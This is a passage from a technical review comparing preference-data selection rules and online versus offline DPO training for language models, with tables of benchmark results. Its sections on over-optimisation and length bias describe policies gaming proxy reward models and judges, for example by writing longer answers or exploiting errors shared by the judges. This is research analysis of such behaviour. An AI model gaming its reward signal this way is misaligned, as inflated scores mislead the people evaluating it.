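In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains over random choice. They had 30 open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, respond to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule chose two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. The rules relied on a reward model that estimated the quality of each response and how uncertain that estimate was. They updated the reward model on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

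They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on each set of pairs with DPO. The table shows the gain in points on AlpacaEval and the average gain across AlpacaEval and three other benchmarks. It also gives the judge's mean scores, out of 5, for the preferred and rejected responses.

| Rule | Average gain | AlpacaEval gain | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
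| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Likely best and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 25.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 28.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | 13.7 | 31.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Three rules from earlier research did worse than random choice. DTS and MaxMinLCB selected excellent responses but paired them with ones almost as good. The two rules that selected for a large difference in quality did far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced a better model than 60,000 random pairs. Random choice therefore isn't hard to beat when the candidate responses vary widely and the rule uses that variation. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest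 models, performance fell substantially.

Much of the lead comes from AlpacaEval. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains are 3.6 points for random choice, 8.3 for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB. The rules that used the reward model also each had their settings tuned separately, while random choice had none to tune. When the experiment was repeated with five random seeds, the average gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, somewhat lower than in the table but still more than twice the gain for random choice. With IPO and another loss called SimPO, random choice performed much better than it had with DPO, but only with a large dataset.

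Fixed pairing matched these results without any labels. It always prefers the response from Qwen 3 32B to the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, the method used to build the Olmo 3 preference data, and it gave the highest average gain with DPO. But a reward model trained on those pairs was much less accurate than one trained on random pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB improved on random pairs for both DPO and reward model training.

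Selection reduced the number of labels needed but not the number of responses generated. Selecting each of 10,000 pairs from 30 responses takes 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need 120,000. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models performed nearly as well as the full pool and would cut the 300,000 to 100,000, although the large models would generate half of them. These experiments also selected from other models' responses before training began. A single policy's responses to a prompt probably differ less in quality, so the same selection rules may help less in online training.

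### Choosing whole prompts

Selecting prompts has produced smaller gains. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) had each model write five responses to every prompt and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each response would beat each of the others. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of these probabilities. It is zero when every pair is evenly matched and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when every pair has a near-certain winner.

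The DPO gradient for a prompt is provably no larger than a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, so a prompt with very low variance can't change the policy much. But this limit falls slowly as variance decreases. At 4% of the maximum variance, it is still about a third of its highest value. Because it is only an upper limit, it also doesn't show that prompts with high variance produce large or useful updates.

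The table compares training on the highest-variance half of the prompts with training on a random half. It gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval and win rates for Arena-Hard.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval, highest half | AlpacaEval, random half | Arena-Hard, highest half | Arena-Hard, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
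| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 18.0 |

Selection beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. A single AlpacaEval win rate in this range has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one difference. The effect may depend on the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the highest-variance half scored 35.1% and the lowest-variance half scored 35.0%.

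In their most striking result, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. They report no result for a random 10%, which might also have beaten the whole dataset, because the full run stopped improving after about two-thirds of the data. *Less is More* (2025) likewise reports better results from a selected 25% of online data than from all of it, but this comparison can't separate the effect of good selection from the effect of using less data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) compared its rule with several other selection methods, and the rule beat all of them in 69% of the tests.

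### When selection pays for itself

Selection can be worthwhile even if each cycle is slow, provided that it saves enough expensive labels. Let the computing for one random cycle cost 1, the computing for one selective cycle cost $k$, and the labels for either cycle cost $L$. If selection reaches the same quality in a fraction $f$ of the cycles, it is cheaper when

$$f\,(k + L) < 1 + L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f < \frac{1+L}{k+L}$$

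With the $k$ of 20.2 that Oh and colleagues measured, the break-even points are as follows.

| Cost of labels per cycle, relative to a random cycle's computing | Selection must need fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% of the cycles |
| 1 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

If labels are free, selection has to eliminate more than 95% of the cycles. If labels cost 100 times as much as the computing, eliminating 16% is enough, since $101/120.2 = 0.84$. Muldrew and colleagues' best result on film reviews, a saving of one third, would break even once labels cost about 37 times as much as the computing.

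Human labels are well above that level. At the rental price of $3 per hour assumed earlier, a random cycle of 9 seconds costs less than one cent, so even one $0.30 label costs about 40 times as much. This supports the argument of Lin and colleagues that the cost of annotation usually justifies extra computing. A reward model's labels cost about as much as the rest of the cycle or less, so selection would have to eliminate more than 90% of the cycles. A rule that needs as many cycles as random choice costs more at any label price, because the break-even point never reaches 100%. With GPT-5 judges, the rule that Oh and colleagues tested did worse than random choice after the same number of cycles.

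The value of $k$ matters as much as the price of labels, and it varies widely between methods. The selection rule in Oh and colleagues' experiment raises the cost of generation because it chooses among finished responses. Asghari and colleagues' method needs 16 responses per prompt anyway, because it trains the policy on the best and worst of them, and its extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters. If $k$ were 1.05, selection would recover its cost by eliminating 5% of the cycles, even if labels were free.

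Choosing prompts before generating responses can also keep $k$ close to 1. DOTA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, used about 3% more compute than random choice and did better. OPTune's ranking takes almost no compute, so even a small real advantage over random regeneration would justify it, but the evidence for such an advantage is weak.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give each method the same total budget for generation, scoring, training and labels. Most experiments instead fix the number of labels or training steps, which leaves out the extra resources that selection uses. If labels are free and $k$ is 20.2, random choice should get about 20 times as many cycles. Since long runs can over-optimise, the comparison should use the best checkpoint at each budget, chosen on separate prompts. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning attempts.

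The same judge should label both the selected pairs and the randomly chosen pairs, and a different judge or human raters should evaluate the results. Otherwise, a selection rule could appear better because it finds the labelling judge's errors sooner.

Three runs per method are too few to detect small differences. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, reliably detecting a 2-point advantage takes about 16 runs of each method. If random choice caused collapses in a third of runs and selection in none, about 20 runs of each would probably reveal the difference. But if collapses were rarer, with true rates of 7% and 4%, as the 27 combinations roughly suggest, it would take about 600 runs of each.

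Each comparison of selection with random choice should use a single model size, and the size should vary between comparisons. Using small, medium and large models from one family would show whether selection's advantage shrinks with size, without also changing the pretraining data. Oh and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters, and they note that models of 70 billion or more could leave even less room for selection to help, or could behave differently.

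## Whether the reported gains are real improvements

Online training raises the score that a labelling model gives, and a similar model usually evaluates the result. In the 27 comparisons by Oh and colleagues, the same judge did both the labelling and the evaluation. If the labelling and evaluating models share an error, the policy can learn to exploit it, and its win rate will rise even if people see no improvement. Human ratings and tests with known answers can help check for this.

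### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard way of measuring over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. Tang and colleagues' golden and proxy models follow the same design.

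As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Suppose $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold score is 1.17 at a KL divergence of 10, peaks at 1.48 at 55, falls to 0.99 at 200 and returns to zero at about 400.

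Larger proxy reward models and more preference pairs reduced the damage. A KL penalty only acted like stopping earlier, and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for the number of pairs, so developers can't use the 2022 results to calculate how far they can safely optimize a policy with a particular dataset.

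Training on fixed data doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the decline in win rates appears even when the judge is a model.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than sampling many responses and keeping the best to achieve the same improvement. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for online and offline training, which makes their comparison at equal divergence fairer, but the two could still differ in how much of their divergence affects quality.

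### Retraining the reward model

New labels on the current policy's responses should make the reward model harder to exploit. If every new reward model is as useful as the first, the formula predicts that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at a divergence of 200 from 1.0 to 4.9.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a more modest benefit. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the responses, and PPO optimised the policy against a newly trained proxy reward model. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range, but some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement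 came in the first three rounds.

The best results came from keeping all earlier labels and restarting the policy from the SFT model each round. When the policy continued from the previous round, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Many online DPO experiments, including those of Tang and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, continue from the latest policy and never retrain the reward model.

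### When offline training won

*CroCo* reports one of the clearest cases of offline DPO beating online DPO. For offline DPO, EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was used as the preferred one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average was used as the rejected one. For online DPO, the policy generated 16 responses per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them.

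The evaluation used seven Danish tests with known answers, on subjects such as idioms, reading comprehension and citizenship. Offline training raised scores by only about 0.6 points, while the online scores varied more and showed no clear improvement.

The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop. When a reward model overrates some feature, the online policy produces more of it, and the reward model then overrates those responses too. The offline policy can learn the same bias from its pairs, but its training doesn't add new responses that exploit the bias further.

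However, Tang and colleagues' online training also used a fixed proxy to score the policy's changing responses, and it still reached a higher peak than offline training and did better at equal KL divergence. Live scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why online training failed in Danish.

The accuracy of the reward model could explain both results. Tang and colleagues' proxy was trained on responses close to the starting policy's own, with labels from a model in the same family. The Skywork model was trained on English preferences but ranked Danish responses. It chose the better response 88% of the time on a test covering 23 languages, but two responses from one policy may be harder to tell apart than the pairs in that test.

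The two experiments also measured different things. Tang and colleagues measured whether the policy satisfied the preferences that the proxy had learned to predict. The Danish tests measured knowledge and comprehension, which may not improve even when a policy's chat responses do.

The number of candidates may matter too. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. The online arm therefore had weaker preferred responses, and Pan and colleagues found that preferred responses matter most. *CroCo* also cites their proof that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply here because the preferred responses were fresh too.

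A more direct test would track the reward and the task scores at equal divergence. A rising reward with flat or falling task scores would support the feedback-loop explanation. The paper calls its result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method with a reduced number of samples. The offline pairs came from the model being trained, so the result is evidence only against repeated sampling.

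### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge can learn to associate length with quality and reward length that adds nothing. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates a response's desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness, from its "information mass", which tends to grow with length. It found that part of DPO's apparent gain in preference came from length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found severe length bias in eight of the ten reward models it examined.

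Offline DPO has this problem too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no relationship between response length and DPO's implicit reward on responses like those in the training data. On unfamiliar responses, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The policy can therefore raise its implicit reward by writing longer responses as it moves away from its training data.

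Repeated rounds can compound the growth in length, because each round starts from longer responses. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), responses averaged about 5,600 characters by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw rate. A version with a length penalty reached a length-controlled rate of 50.5%. New responses were still useful, since extra passes over the first round's pairs brought no significant gain.

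Length control can change a win rate considerably. Suppose the log-odds of the judge preferring the model are 0.1 at equal length, and the model's extra length adds 0.6. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%, and the length-controlled rate is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%.

The length correction is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. That six-point range is wider than many of the gains reported for selection rules, though much smaller than the 30-point gap between online and offline DPO in Meta's chat experiment. Dubois and colleagues also note that judges tend to favour their own outputs and responses containing lists, and the length correction adjusts for neither bias.

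### Comparisons judged by people

Few direct comparisons use human ratings. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), two raters compared each method's responses with those of a strong language model on 200 prompts from each of two datasets. PPO, which trains online, had a win rate of 67.9% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 64.7% for DPO. On TL;DR summarisation, the rates were 63.7% and 60.5%. With 200 prompts, each rate has a standard error of more than 3 points, so both differences could be noise. The two methods also use different losses, so even a real difference might not come from training online.

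The raters sometimes disagreed with model judges, which occasionally rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims, especially about obscure subjects. The table shows which measure some of the main results are based on.

| Comparison | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, online and offline DPO | People and Gemini Pro | Online better |
| Rafailov and colleagues, offline DPO and PPO | People and GPT-4 | People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time |
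| *TUR-DPO*, DPO and PPO | People | PPO about 3 points higher |
| Tang and colleagues | A model in place of people | Online better |
| Swamy and colleagues | GPT-4o | Online better |
| Meta's chat experiment | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Online better |
| Asghari and colleagues, old and new labels | Simulated people | New labels better |
| Meta's mathematics experiment | Known answers | Online better |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B model | A program that checks instructions | Online better |
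| *CroCo* | Known answers | Offline slightly better |

The strongest evidence for online DPO from human evaluation comes from Guo and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which used small models and also had different labellers for the online and offline arms. The experiments that most carefully isolate the effect of fresh responses use models to judge the results.

Human ratings can also confirm a result from a biased measure. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) evaluated search answers with the same reward system it used in training. DPO tended to exploit length and often missed complex safety constraints, and a version of GRPO without hard constraints in its reward had unstable safety scores. Human experts who didn't know which model had written each answer also preferred the paper's final model.

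### Factual accuracy and safety

Offline and online training can improve factual accuracy by similar amounts but differ in their effects on other qualities of the responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make more accurate claims and evaluated it on six datasets. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 22.8 percentage points when followed by offline DPO and by 23.1 when followed by online GRPO. But the offline model's responses won 37.8% of comparisons with the starting model's, while the online model's won 54.4%.

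The online model also included 23% more detail, so it didn't become more accurate simply by making fewer claims. The paper attributes the improvement to both on-policy training and a reward function that covered accuracy, detail and relevance, so fresh responses may explain only part of the difference in quality.

Preference tuning can make a model less accurate if the labels reward confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% and Gemma-2-2B's from 9.8% to 14.2%. A version that accounted for factual accuracy lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. These results concern the training objective, and fresh responses wouldn't fix the problem if the labeller still preferred confident errors.

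Safety tests don't consistently favour online training either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that DPO had the best safety results of several methods, including PPO, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. DPO was also one of the two methods whose factual accuracy carried over best to unfamiliar prompts.

A model can improve on its training pairs without behaving more safely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports attempts to train a Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO, on the model's own responses and on pairs from other sources. In the on-policy attempt, training accuracy was close to 100%, yet the model's responses didn't change. Neither approach stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The attempts involved two generations of the model, so their results can't be used to rank the approaches.

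### Diversity

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of a drawback specific to online DPO. They asked trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format, and sampled 10,000 responses from each. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid responses, averaged over the three attributes.

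| Training | Diversity | Valid responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| Online SFT | 17.1% | 99.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DPO was more stable during training than offline DPO, but it reduced diversity by almost two-thirds. As the policy's responses became less varied, the pairs it learned from did too. Average scores from a separate reward model were almost the same for offline and online DPO, so the drop in diversity would not have shown up in a quality score alone.

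DivPO, the researchers' alternative, labels an unusual response as preferred and a common one as rejected, while still teaching the model to follow the format. With these pairs, online training increased diversity more than offline training did. Online training therefore amplified whatever the labels favoured, including variety. The experiment used a single prompt, and the effect may be smaller across many tasks.

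RLHF and DPO also both tend to make responses less varied, regardless of when the responses are sampled. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the two methods' shared optimum greatly over-represents majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes A $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely as B, so it gives A more than 98% of the time.

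Earlier training can affect output diversity more than either method does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, using 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Model | SFT | Offline DPO | Online reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
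|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

A third group of models went straight from pretraining to online reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Those models learned mainly from rewards for checkable tasks, and on creative writing they beat the base model only about half the time. The reasoning and instruct models won more than 97% of such comparisons, as judged by a model. Better writing may therefore require losing some variety, and some of the lost variety was never useful, such as a range of wrong answers to a mathematics problem.

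### Keeping earlier abilities

*Retaining by Doing* provides the strongest evidence that on-policy training preserves what a model already knows. It compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct responses with GRPO, which trains a model on its own responses. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on tasks that the training did not target, including mathematics and two safety tests.

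| Training target | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler on-policy algorithm also caused little forgetting, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own responses. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but it also reduced the gain on the target task.

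These experiments used checkable rewards rather than preference pairs, so they don't show that online DPO would forget less than offline DPO. *CroCo* suggests that training on fixed pairs can also preserve abilities. Offline DPO on the models' own responses lowered a language's average score by at most 1.3 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning on translated data lowered it by up to 11.3. Oh and colleagues found that online DPO sometimes caused large losses of general ability, even though every pair came from the policy being trained.
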